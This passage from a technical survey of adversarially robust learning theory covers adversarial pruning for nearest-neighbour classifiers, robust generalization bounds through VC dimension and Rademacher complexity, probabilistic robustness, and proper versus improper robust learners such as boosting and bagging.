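With Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm used about 157 neighbours per point on the first two datasets and about 136 on Abalone. Against attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, it beat both standard 1-NN and adversarially trained 1-NN, which adds attacked copies of the training points with their original labels, at every radius on Halfmoon and Abalone. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the others at small radii and more accurate at large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker MNIST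 result to the small number of images relative to their dimension.

These attacks were heuristic. One moved the test input straight towards the closest training point with a different label, which is not always the shortest way to change the output. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with an exact attack. The inputs nearest to each training point form a convex region, so the attack finds the closest point in every region with a different label and picks the nearest of these. On standard 1-NN for the same two digits, reduced to 25 dimensions, the largest change to any coordinate averaged 0.161 for the straight-line attack and 0.070 for the exact attack. Heuristic attacks can therefore make 1-NN look more than twice as robust as it is.

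### Adversarial pruning

The Bayes classifier is not always robust, so a procedure that converges to it may not be robust either. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which the label probabilities oscillate around one half over distances much shorter than r. The Bayes classifier changes its prediction with each oscillation and has an astuteness of 0, whereas a constant classifier has an astuteness of 1/2.

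Yang and colleagues aim instead for the classifier with the highest astuteness, which is the same as the adversarial Bayes classifier. Their method, adversarial pruning, keeps the largest subset of the training data in which differently labelled points are at least 2r apart, and trains any non-parametric classifier on it. Non-parametric methods, such as nearest neighbours and decision trees, classify an input from the training data around it. With two classes, the matching procedure for the sample optimum finds the largest such subset. With three or more, a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

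They compared defences for 1-NN by how far an exact attack had to move correctly classified test points to change their predicted label, relative to undefended 1-NN. Across nine datasets, pruning tied with the earlier algorithm on four and did better on five. On Halfmoon, pruning raised the average distance by a factor of 2.78 and the earlier algorithm by 2.00. On the digits 1 and 7, the factors were 1.39 and 1.06. Adversarial training reduced the distance on eight of the nine datasets. The score excludes misclassified points, so a defence can improve it by sacrificing accuracy.

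The 2018 paper considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it as unstable, because a slightly different sample can lead to a very different subset. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri nevertheless proved that pruning followed by k-NN converges for every distribution as long as k/n tends to zero, a condition that allows even k = 1. With enough data, the resulting classifier's astuteness at any radius slightly below r comes arbitrarily close to the best astuteness possible at r.

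The running example shows how both can be true. Pruning leaves a gap of width 0.2 around the class boundary, which may by chance lie mostly to the left or to the right. The resulting 1-NN threshold can therefore fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but all of these thresholds are equally robust.

With 10% label noise and r = 0.1, the rules have these limits:

| Rule | Accuracy | Robustness | Astuteness |
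|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| 11-NN | just under 90% | 0 | 0 |
| k-NN with k of order √(n log n) | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 1-NN after pruning | 82% to 90% | 80% | 72% |

No classifier has an astuteness above 72% here. To reach it, pruning discards about 28% of the training data.

After pruning, 1-NN on the remaining points attains the optimal robust risk on the sample. By the convergence theorem, its robust risk over D also approaches the optimum over D, apart from the small reduction in radius.

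**Separated data.** If the distribution is r-separated, its labels contain no noise, and 1-NN becomes fully astute without pruning. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that some accurate methods do not, using the example of a histogram classifier, which splits the input space into ever smaller cells and takes a majority vote in each. Half the data are labelled 1 and lie between 0 and 0.25, and the other half are labelled −1 and lie between 0.5 and 1. The region from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives data, so it keeps the default label of −1. The classifier's accuracy tends to 100%, but its astuteness tends to only 80%, because an adversary with r = 0.1 can push any input labelled 1 that lies above 0.15 into the empty region. 1-NN places its boundary near 0.375, too far from both classes for the adversary to push an input across it.

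Their sufficient condition treats the classifier as a weighted vote of the training points. It requires the total weight of distant points to tend to zero at every location the adversary can reach, not just at typical inputs. In an experiment on noiseless half-moons, the astuteness of 1-NN rose to 1 as the training set grew, while that of the histogram fell to about 0.5.

### Robustness regions that adapt to the data

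A single radius can be too large where the classes are close and needlessly small where they are far apart. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) proposes a target without a fixed radius, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. It agrees with the Bayes classifier on inputs that D can produce, and it gives any other input the Bayes label of the nearest such input.

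For each x, the required robustness region contains the points that are closer to x than to any input where the Bayes label differs or the two labels are equally likely. The Bayes classifier is constant on each region, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. This is partly true by definition, because the regions shrink wherever a conflict would arise. In the running example, the region around 0.3 extends up to 0.4, and the region around 0.49 extends only to 0.495. The region includes every change of up to 0.1 for 60% of inputs, although the Bayes classifier keeps the same label under all such changes for 80%.

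k-NN converges to this target for every distribution if and only if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. (Convergence here means robustness on slightly smaller regions, which can come arbitrarily close to the full ones.) To show that order log n is too small, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri take inputs uniform between 0 and 1, where an input x has label 1 with probability x. Slightly below 0.5, label 0 is only a little more likely. A group of k neighbours there has a wrong majority with a probability that falls exponentially in k. If k is of order log n, this is a power of 1/n, and close enough to 0.5 the power is less than 1. There are roughly n/k separate groups, so some group almost certainly has a wrong majority.

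The threshold is far below √(dn log n), but it does not settle the question left open in 2018. When the data have no gaps, the adaptive region reaches only halfway from x to the class boundary, while the earlier theorem covers almost the whole distance.

### How quickly robustness improves

The convergence theorems promise robustness eventually, without a rate that holds for every distribution. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* derives rates under two assumptions. The probability of label 1 must vary smoothly with the input, to a degree β, and it must rarely be close to one half, as measured by an exponent α. When αβ is below 1 and the smoothness is the same in all directions, the best guaranteed excess of the robust risk over the ordinary Bayes risk is of order

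$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

More data shrink only the first term, not the second, which is the worst-case effect of the adversary. In one dimension with β = 1 and α = 1/2, the terms are n^(−1/2) and r^(3/4). They are similar in size when r is of order n^(−2/3), or about 0.01 for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. At larger radii, more data bring little improvement.

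To reach this rate, the classifier must smooth more as the attack grows. With β = 1, it should fit the data over regions whose width is at least of order √r, even if a narrower width would be more accurate. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) reports that strong attacks similarly require wider smoothing when the task is to predict a number.

In this example, tuning a classifier only for accuracy makes it slightly less robust. At r = n^(−1/2), its guaranteed excess robust risk is of order n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). Both tend to zero, and at a million examples they differ by a factor of about 1.8.

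The same paper tested a classifier of this kind on 569 breast tumours, described by three measurements of their cell nuclei. Averaged over 100 random splits and attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its test error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two forms of adversarial training for neural networks, 8.9% for nearest neighbours with adversarial pruning, and 9.6% for the modified 1-NN of Wang and colleagues. Nearest-neighbour methods should do well in only three dimensions, but they were not the best choice for a sample of a few hundred, despite their guarantee of robustness in the limit.

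## Inferring robust error on the distribution from a sample

The convergence theorems for nearest neighbours describe what happens as the data grow without limit, but they give no figure for a classifier that someone has already trained. A fresh test sample does. Fix the classifier f, then draw a sample T of n new examples from D. The robust loss on each example is 0 or 1 and averages R_U(f; D), so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, applies directly:

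$$\Pr\big[\,|R_U(f;T)-R_U(f;D)|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)). The margin is about 1.4 percentage points either way for 10,000 test examples, and 4.3 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula does not depend on the input dimension or the size of U(x). Estimating robust error therefore takes no more test examples for an adversary with 10^200 options per image than for one with two, although each robust loss is much harder to compute for the first.

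The margin widens when someone tests K classifiers on the same sample and reports the best. The chance that at least one of the K estimates is off by t or more is at most K times the chance for a single estimate, so ln 40 becomes ln(40K). With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

### Attacks and certificates on the same test points

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to robust error requires computing the robust loss on every test point. For neural networks, one usually has only an attack, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy on those points, and perhaps a certificate, which gives a lower bound.

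The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back into U(x) whenever it leaves. Because such attacks are imperfect, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) also considers the weaker goal of limiting how often one given attacker succeeds. A test sample estimates accuracy against one fixed attack to within the Hoeffding margin, but robust accuracy is a different quantity, and more test data do not reduce the gap between them.

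Many certificates replace the search for the worst perturbation with an easier optimization problem whose answer is at least as bad. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes two examples, semidefinite and linear programs. The easier problem can overstate the damage, so a certificate can fail on a point where the classifier is robust.

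The two uncertainties add up. Suppose a certificate covers 4,000 of 10,000 test images and an attack fails on 5,500. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 55%, and, with 95% confidence, robust accuracy over D is between 38.6% and 56.4%. With a million test images and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 39.9% to 55.1%. Narrowing it much further would require a stronger attack or a tighter certificate.

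For some classifiers, such as 1-NN and half-spaces (classifiers with a flat decision boundary), the attack can be exact, which makes the two bounds equal.

### When the classifier depends on the sample

The margin for one fixed classifier does not apply to the training error of a classifier that RERM has chosen. Uniform convergence deals with this by bounding the gap for every classifier in H at once:

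$$\sup_{f\in H}\big|R_U(f;S)-R_U(f;D)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The classifier that RERM picks then has a population robust risk at most ε above its empirical robust risk. The best classifier in H has an empirical robust risk at most ε above its population robust risk, and RERM's choice does at least as well on the sample. RERM therefore comes within 2ε of the best population robust risk in H. Uniform convergence guarantees before training that minimizing robust error on the sample will produce a classifier with near-optimal population robust risk in H, whereas a test set can check a classifier after training.

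In the one-dimensional example, the robust errors of each threshold form a single interval of inputs. For thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, this interval has width 0.2 and is centred on the threshold. Uniform convergence therefore requires the share of sample points in each interval to be close to the interval's probability. With 10,000 examples, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality for distribution functions gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points for all thresholds together, twice the margin for one fixed threshold. With five examples, an interval of width 0.2 can easily contain none of them, as happened in the original sample.

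### The adversarial VC dimension

For a general class H, the argument uses the classifiers' robust losses. The robust loss of each f in H assigns 0 or 1 to every labelled example (x, y). The VC dimension of the class of these losses is called the adversarial VC dimension of H. It is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the robust losses produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. If it equals v, the largest gap over H between robust error on the distribution and on a sample of n examples is at most of order √(v/n), apart from a term for the confidence level. Montasser traces such arguments for the robust risk to Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal in 2018, among others.

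The adversarial VC dimension can be smaller than the ordinary one. Dictators, functions that return one of their n input bits, have an ordinary VC dimension of log₂ n, rounded down. Against an adversary who can flip one bit, every dictator's robust loss is always 1, so the adversarial VC dimension is 0. For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension is larger. It can be infinite even when the ordinary one is 1, and uniform convergence can then fail.

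Half-spaces in d dimensions have ordinary VC dimension d + 1. As Yin and colleagues report, Cullina and colleagues proved that an adversary does not increase it. In the proof for norm balls, the classifier is the sign of w·x + b, and each example has the score s = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is correct. An adversary who can move x by r lowers every score by the same amount, t = r‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for pixelwise changes and the Euclidean length for Euclidean ones. The robust loss is 0 if s > t and 1 otherwise, counting ties as errors.

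Now take any d + 2 labelled examples. Their scores depend linearly on only d + 1 numbers, the entries of w and b. Some fixed coefficients a₁, …, a_{d+2}, not all zero, therefore satisfy Σaᵢsᵢ = 0 for every half-space. Reverse all their signs if necessary, so that they add up to at least zero. If a half-space were robustly correct on exactly the examples with positive coefficients, those examples would have scores above t and the others scores of at most t. This would imply

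$$\sum_i a_i s_i> t\sum_i a_i\ge 0,$$

which contradicts the sum being zero. No half-space produces that pattern, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most d + 1. It is exactly d + 1, because half-spaces can separate the corners of a very large simplex in every way with more than r to spare.

For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, √(v/n) is about 0.11 for half-spaces, both with and without an adversary. This figure ignores constants, so it shows how the bound scales but can't be used as a margin.

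### Where input dimension enters the Rademacher bounds

VC bounds depend on the number of parameters and ignore their size. Rademacher complexity can take account of size. It measures how well a class of functions g can match random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, on the sample points zᵢ:

$$\mathfrak R_S(G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

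A class that can match arbitrary noise can also fit accidents of the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues use the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's population risk is at most its empirical risk plus

$$2\,\mathfrak R_S(G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where G is the class of losses. It holds for robust losses as well, so the remaining problem is to find out how much the adversary raises the complexity.

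They answered this for linear functions w·x whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, against changes of up to r in every coordinate. The adversary's best move is to shift each coordinate by r against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x) to

$$y(w\cdot x)-r\|w\|_1 .$$

Under a Euclidean weight bound (p = 2), ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, which it reaches when all the weights have the same size. In general the maximum is W d^{1/q}, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The penalty is the same for every example, so it can match the random signs only through their average, which is typically of size 1/√n. The adversary therefore adds at most

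$$\frac{rWd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

to the Rademacher complexity. A matching lower bound shows that no better analysis can remove this term, except for a constant factor. With an l1 bound on the weights (p = 1), the factor d^{1/q} is 1 and the dimension disappears.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations in any l_p norm and determines when the dimension term appears. By the same calculation, the extra term is rW/√n times the largest dual norm that weights of size 1 can have. This gives the following factors for d inputs.

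| Bound on the weights | Pixelwise perturbations | Euclidean perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| l1 (sum of absolute weights) | 1 | 1 |
| l2 (Euclidean length) | √d | 1 |
| l∞ (largest absolute weight) | d | √d |

An l1 bound removes the dimension from the formula partly by allowing fewer classifiers. A weight vector with Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 features has an l1 norm of 100, so a classifier that needs all those features needs a large W. The l1 bound is most useful when a few features are enough. In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that l1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, could reduce the robust generalization gap, and that the gap grew with the input dimension.

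The adversary leaves the VC dimension of half-spaces unchanged but raises the Rademacher complexity of linear functions. These results are compatible because the VC bound depends on the input dimension even without an adversary. With a Euclidean bound on the weights, the ordinary Rademacher bound depends instead on the length of the inputs, so it can be small in any number of dimensions. The adversary makes this bound depend on the input dimension too.

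How much this matters depends on the data. With p = 2, the ordinary complexity is at most W/√n times the typical length of an input. The adversary adds r√d, the Euclidean length of the largest pixelwise perturbation, to the input length in this bound. If typical pixel values are around 0.5, an image has a length of about 0.5√d, so a perturbation of 0.031 raises the bound by only about 6%, whatever the dimension. If the inputs are sparse vectors of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, a change of 0.05 in every coordinate multiplies the bound by six. High dimension alone therefore does not explain a large robust generalization gap on photographs, at least for linear classifiers.

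These bounds need a loss that changes gradually with the score, but the classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when the score changes sign. Yin and colleagues therefore use the ramp loss, which is 1 for scores of at most 0 and falls linearly to 0 at a score of γ. It lies between the classification error and the loss that counts every score of at most γ as an error. For binary linear classifiers, the population robust risk is therefore at most the share of training examples with an attacked score of at most γ, plus 2/γ times the complexity, plus the confidence term. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, generalize this margin argument as "sandwich uniform convergence" and use it to prove new guarantees for RERM.

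**Neural networks.** Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector) is at most s. Against pixelwise changes, the Rademacher complexity is at least of order

$$s\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+r\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big),$$

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared input lengths. Known upper bounds without an adversary depend on the dimension only logarithmically when the weight norms are bounded. It is not surprising that √d reappears here, since such networks can imitate linear classifiers.

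For networks with one hidden layer, they bounded the loss computed from a semidefinite certificate instead of the true robust loss. If the absolute weights in the first layer sum to at most b₁, and b₂ bounds a norm of the second layer, the adversary adds only 2rb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the bound, with no explicit factor of d. A good certified result on the training set can therefore carry over to new inputs. The bound is informative only when most training points are certified with a margin of γ.

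The lower bounds on complexity concern the worst function in the class. They rule out a small uniform bound on the gap between robust error on the sample and on the distribution, but they do not show that the gap is large for the network found by a particular training procedure.

### Finite perturbation sets

If every U(x) contains at most k inputs, uniform convergence works for any class of finite VC dimension d. A sample of n examples has at most nk perturbed versions. By Sauer's lemma, a classical counting result, classifiers from H can label those nk inputs in at most

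$$\Big(\frac{enk}{d}\Big)^d$$

ways when nk is at least d. The labels determine all the robust losses, so the number of loss patterns is no larger. For n examples to show all 2ⁿ patterns, n can be at most of order d log k, which therefore bounds the adversarial VC dimension (for k of at least 2).

An earlier bound for this setting applied only to finite classes and required on the order of log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴ examples. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, gave a bound that covers infinite classes and requires about kd/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, plus log(1/δ)/ε². They also extended it to multiclass and real-valued prediction. For RERM in the realizable setting, Montasser credits them with a bound of order d log(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. This bound agrees with the counting argument.

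The bound's usefulness depends on whether it grows with k or log k. For 1,000 possible rotations and shifts of an image, ln k is about 7. For the 10^200 neighbours of an MNIST image, it is about 460, so the logarithmic bound requires several hundred times as many examples as ordinary learning, and a bound proportional to k would be useless. Montasser showed in 2026 that improper learners can remove the log k factor.

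### Lipschitz functions

More and colleagues proved that under squared error, an adversary of any radius at most doubles the upper bound on complexity for the class of all L-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. Let f⁺(x) be the highest value of f in the ball around x and f⁻(x) the lowest. The robust loss is the larger of (f⁺(x) − y)² and (f⁻(x) − y)². Both f⁺ and f⁻ are L-Lipschitz, so the robust loss is the maximum of two ordinary losses from the same class, and taking the maximum at most doubles the Rademacher complexity. This argument does not apply to linear functions, because the adversary subtracts r‖w‖₁ from the score, which generally takes the function outside the original class.

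The Lipschitz class is so large that this gives little comfort in high dimensions. More and colleagues bound the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within η by a constant times

$$\Big(\frac{1+LM}{\eta}\Big)^d,$$

where M is the diameter of the input space. With LM = 1, η = 0.1 and d = 10, the expression is already about 10^13. The number of examples that uniform convergence needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even without an adversary.

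They also used their lower bound on the robust generalization gap to derive a lower bound on complexity. In the earlier numerical case, the gap was at least 0.09. If such a fit is possible on a sample of 10,000 points, then at 95% confidence the robust losses have an expected Rademacher complexity of at least 0.02. Since a small L limits the complexity of the class, fitting below the noise level again requires L to be at least of order n^{1/d}, as in the distribution-free version of the law of robustness. When they considered only functions with small robust loss, their bound on L also depended on the radius.

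### Robustness to most perturbations

A worst-case loss counts an example as an error even if one perturbation in a billion succeeds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed ignoring rare failures. They draw a random perturbation z of x from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the ball, and count an error only if

$$\Pr_z[f(z)\ne y]>\rho .$$

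Here ρ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, not a robustness radius. Even with ρ = 0, the requirement is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness, because it ignores bad perturbations whose total probability is zero. The rule also differs from averaging over random noise, because the average can be low even when a few inputs have very high error rates.

In the one-dimensional example, with perturbations uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the requirements give these risks:

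| Requirement | Threshold at 0.50 | Threshold at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under all perturbations | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correct under at least 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Correct under at least half | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average error under a random perturbation | 0.05 | 0.052 |

The worst-case risk cannot separate the two thresholds, whereas the last two rows favour the true labelling.

The relaxation weakens the robustness requirement much more in high dimensions. For a half-space classifier and a Euclidean ball of radius r around an image with 784 pixels, a random point in the ball is typically only about r/28 closer to the decision boundary, or farther from it, than the image is. If the boundary is r/12 away, about 99% of the ball keeps the image's label, so the classifier satisfies the relaxed requirement with ρ = 0.01, but an adversary can still change the label with a perturbation of about r/12.

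For the two Gaussian classes with means at distance 2 from the origin and r = 0.5, the worst-case robust risk was 6.7%. In 784 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, the probabilistic risk of the same classifier is 2.5%, close to its ordinary error of 2.3%. Robey and colleagues show that in high-dimensional settings probabilistic robustness requires no loss of ordinary accuracy. This may be because the requirement becomes weaker as the dimension grows, as it does in the half-space calculation. Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable standard for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but not for an adversary who searches for the rare perturbations that cause errors.

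They also trained networks for this standard, using less computation than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points in a test of robustness to 99% of the points in each pixelwise ball.

Robey and colleagues state that probabilistically robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary empirical risk minimization, while adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many. The first claim does not hold for every class. Raman and colleagues proved that for each ρ below 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistically robust loss. Their proof uses perturbations drawn uniformly from ordinary norm balls.

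The construction uses the jump in the loss at ρ. Every classifier in the class errs on a region that fills exactly a share ρ of each of m separate balls, the largest share that incurs no loss. Each classifier also errs on tiny extra regions in some of the balls, which raise its share of errors there above ρ. These extra regions differ between classifiers, so no two inputs can receive all four pairs of labels, yet the losses on the m centres take every possible pattern.

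A loss that rises gradually instead of jumping avoids this problem. Raman and colleagues showed that empirical risk minimization learns every class of finite VC dimension when the loss is a Lipschitz function of the average of y·f(z) over random perturbations, where f is the classifier, z is the perturbed input and y is the label, either 1 or −1. Averaging over perturbations does not increase the bound on Rademacher complexity, and applying a loss with Lipschitz constant L multiplies the bound by at most L.

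For example, let the loss be 0 when the predictor errs on at most 1% of an input's perturbations, and rise linearly to 1 at 2%. Its Lipschitz constant is 50, so the bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of up to 2,500. The fraction of inputs on which the learned predictor errs on more than 2% of perturbations is then at most ε above the lowest fraction on which any predictor in H errs on more than 1%. A steeper rise brings the two thresholds closer together but increases the bound on the number of examples.

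**An adversary who chooses the noise.** Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, let the adversary choose a probability distribution u from a set U(x), after which chance determines the altered input:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{u\in U(x)}\Pr_{z\sim u}[f(z)\ne y]\Big].$$

With a single distribution for each input, this is the average error under random noise. If every distribution puts all its weight on one point, it is the usual robust risk with a finite perturbation set. For at most k distributions per input, they proved that a proper learner needs of order

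$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\log\frac{mk}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

training examples in the agnostic setting, where d is the VC dimension. For each example, the learner also draws m random perturbations from each distribution, with m of order log(1/ε)/ε². For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, this means about 2,300 perturbations per training example, ignoring constants. They extend the result to infinite sets U(x) if k representative distributions approximate all the others.

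This relaxation can still provide worst-case robustness. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote. Moving the input a short distance changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. Ahmadi and colleagues observe that a low error rate around the clean input therefore implies a low one around the altered input. If the noise has standard deviation τ in each coordinate, a Euclidean shift of τ/4 raises the error rate under noise by at most 10 percentage points.

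Suppose the error rate under noise at a test point is at most 5%. A shift of 1.1τ raises it to at most 47%, so an exact majority vote remains correct for every such shift. This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. In practice, one must estimate each error rate from a finite number of noisy copies. The share of points in a fresh test sample that meet the 5% condition is a lower bound on the vote's robust accuracy, subject to the same Hoeffding margin.

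## When minimising robust error on the sample fails, and what works instead

Uniform convergence justifies RERM for half-spaces and for finite perturbation sets, but uniform convergence can fail for other classes of finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it gets. Improper learners avoid this failure, but until 2026 the best general bound on the number of examples they need could be exponential in the VC dimension. Two papers from August and September 2026 reduce this bound to the ordinary rate, up to a constant factor.

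### Private error points

The construction begins with a set of inputs called centres, all labelled 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier outputs 0 at a few private points, which it shares with no other classifier, and 1 everywhere else. The private points lie inside the perturbation sets of some centres but are never centres themselves.

Two centres are enough to show the effect. Put them at 0.2 and 0.6 on the line, with r = 0.1, and take four classifiers:

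| Classifier | Inputs it labels 0 | Robust loss at 0.2 | Robust loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| h₄ | 0.15 and 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses take all four patterns on the two centres, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The ordinary VC dimension is 1. Labelling two inputs in all four ways requires one classifier that outputs 0 on both and another that outputs 0 on only the first, but in this class at most one classifier outputs 0 on any given input.

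The same construction works for m centres. It uses 2^m classifiers, one for each subset of the centres, and each classifier errs near the centres in its subset. The adversarial VC dimension is then at least m, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

Isolated error points can exist in a finite input space if it is large enough. With m centres, half of the 2^m classifiers err near any given centre, and each of them needs its own error point there, so each perturbation set must contain 2^(m−1) such points. The 10^200 neighbours of an MNIST image would be enough for roughly 660 centres. Montasser and colleagues conclude that when each perturbation set has k inputs, a proper learner sometimes needs on the order of log k examples, even if the VC dimension is 1.

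### Why every proper learner fails

The following construction defeats every proper learner that sees n examples. It starts with 3n centres and keeps only the classifiers that err near exactly n of them. The distribution D is uniform over 2n of the centres, chosen at random and unknown to the learner. One classifier errs only near the n centres that D leaves out, so it has zero robust error on D and the problem is realizable.

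With n = 1 there are three centres, A, B and C, and three classifiers, each of which errs near one centre. Suppose the learner sees A, and the other centre in D is B or C with equal probability. RERM rules out the classifier that errs near A, but the sample doesn't help it choose between the other two. Its population robust risk is 1/2 if it picks the classifier that errs near the other centre in D and 0 otherwise, so its expected risk is 1/4. Its empirical robust risk is 0 in both cases.

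The same holds for every n. The sample contains at most n of the 2n centres in D, so each unseen centre belongs to D with probability at least 1/2. Every classifier the learner can pick errs near n centres, and on average at least n/2 of these belong to D, so the expected risk is at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4. Since a risk cannot exceed 1, for some choice of D the risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

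A larger sample would solve this problem, because the learner would eventually see every centre in D. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine one copy of the construction for every n into a single class. Classifiers from one copy output 0 on the centres of all the other copies, so they are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and for every sample size it contains a copy too large for the sample to cover.

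An improper learner can succeed on any of these copies by outputting the majority vote of any three classifiers in the copy, which is not itself in the class. Each input gets the label 0 from at most one classifier in the copy, so the vote outputs 1 everywhere and has zero robust risk.

The construction shows that finite VC dimension does not guarantee that proper learning succeeds. Proper learning may still succeed for the classes people use, and it does for half-spaces. Montasser and colleagues left open whether it succeeds for particular neural network architectures.

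### The boosting learner of 2019

The same paper gave the first improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map. Its sample bound involves the dual VC dimension d*, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H that produces every possible pattern of outputs as the input varies. Two overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, since an input can lie in both, in either one alone, or in neither. Three intervals have six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces, too few for eight patterns. So the dual VC dimension of intervals is 2, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. In general, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

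In the realizable setting, the learner works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, which is of order d. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. List all the altered inputs that the adversary could make from the training examples, with the labels of the originals. Wherever several of them produce the same pattern of errors across the pool, keep only one.
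3. Run boosting on this finite list. Boosting builds a vote in rounds, each time giving more weight to the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong and adding a classifier that does well under the new weights. For any weighting, some classifier in the pool has an error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every altered input.
4. Keep a selection of the votes, of order d* in number, that still has a correct majority everywhere on the list.

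The final vote has zero empirical robust risk. It also has low population robust risk, because a small part of the sample determines it completely. If k of the n training examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, there are at most n^k votes it could have been. The other n − k examples act as a test set for each of these. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population robust risk is therefore at most

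$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

With n = 10,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 9.3%.

For the boosting learner, k is of order d·d*, and the number of examples it needs is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta .$$

If d = 10 and d* = 2,047, then d·d* is 20,470. Even with a constant of 1, guaranteeing a robust risk of at most 10% would take about 3 million examples. The learner also makes on the order of n^d calls to RERM.

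### Why a vote can be more robust than its members

In August 2026, Montasser removed the factor d* from the sample bound using a much simpler learner, which trains RERM on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. This is bagging, or bootstrap aggregation, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996.

Voting helps because the adversary must find a single input z in U(x) that at least half of the classifiers get wrong, rather than one that fools just one classifier.

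To see why such inputs are rare, suppose the adversary had to fix a rule φ before the training data were drawn, sending each x to some φ(x) in U(x). Learning to label φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. In the realizable setting, RERM makes no errors on any altered version of its training examples, including the versions chosen by φ, so it has zero training error on this problem. A classical bound then shows that, for most x, only a small fraction of possible training samples lead to a classifier that is wrong at φ(x).

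The rule may depend on D and on the learning algorithm, just not on the particular sample. It can therefore send each x to the input on which the largest share of possible RERM classifiers fail. Writing f_S for the classifier trained on S, Montasser obtains

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\big[f_S(z)\neq y\big]^2\Big]\le c\,\frac dn$$

for a universal constant c. By Markov's inequality, the adversary can find an input that fools at least half of these classifiers for at most a share 4cd/n of examples. If the supremum came before the probability over S were taken, the adversary could tailor z to each classifier, and the private-point construction shows that the average might then never fall.

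The learner has only one sample, so it imitates fresh ones. For each member of the vote, it picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1 and draws t examples with replacement from the first t. The vote needs a number of members of order d* + log(1/δ). In the realizable setting, it reaches population robust risk ε with a number of examples of order

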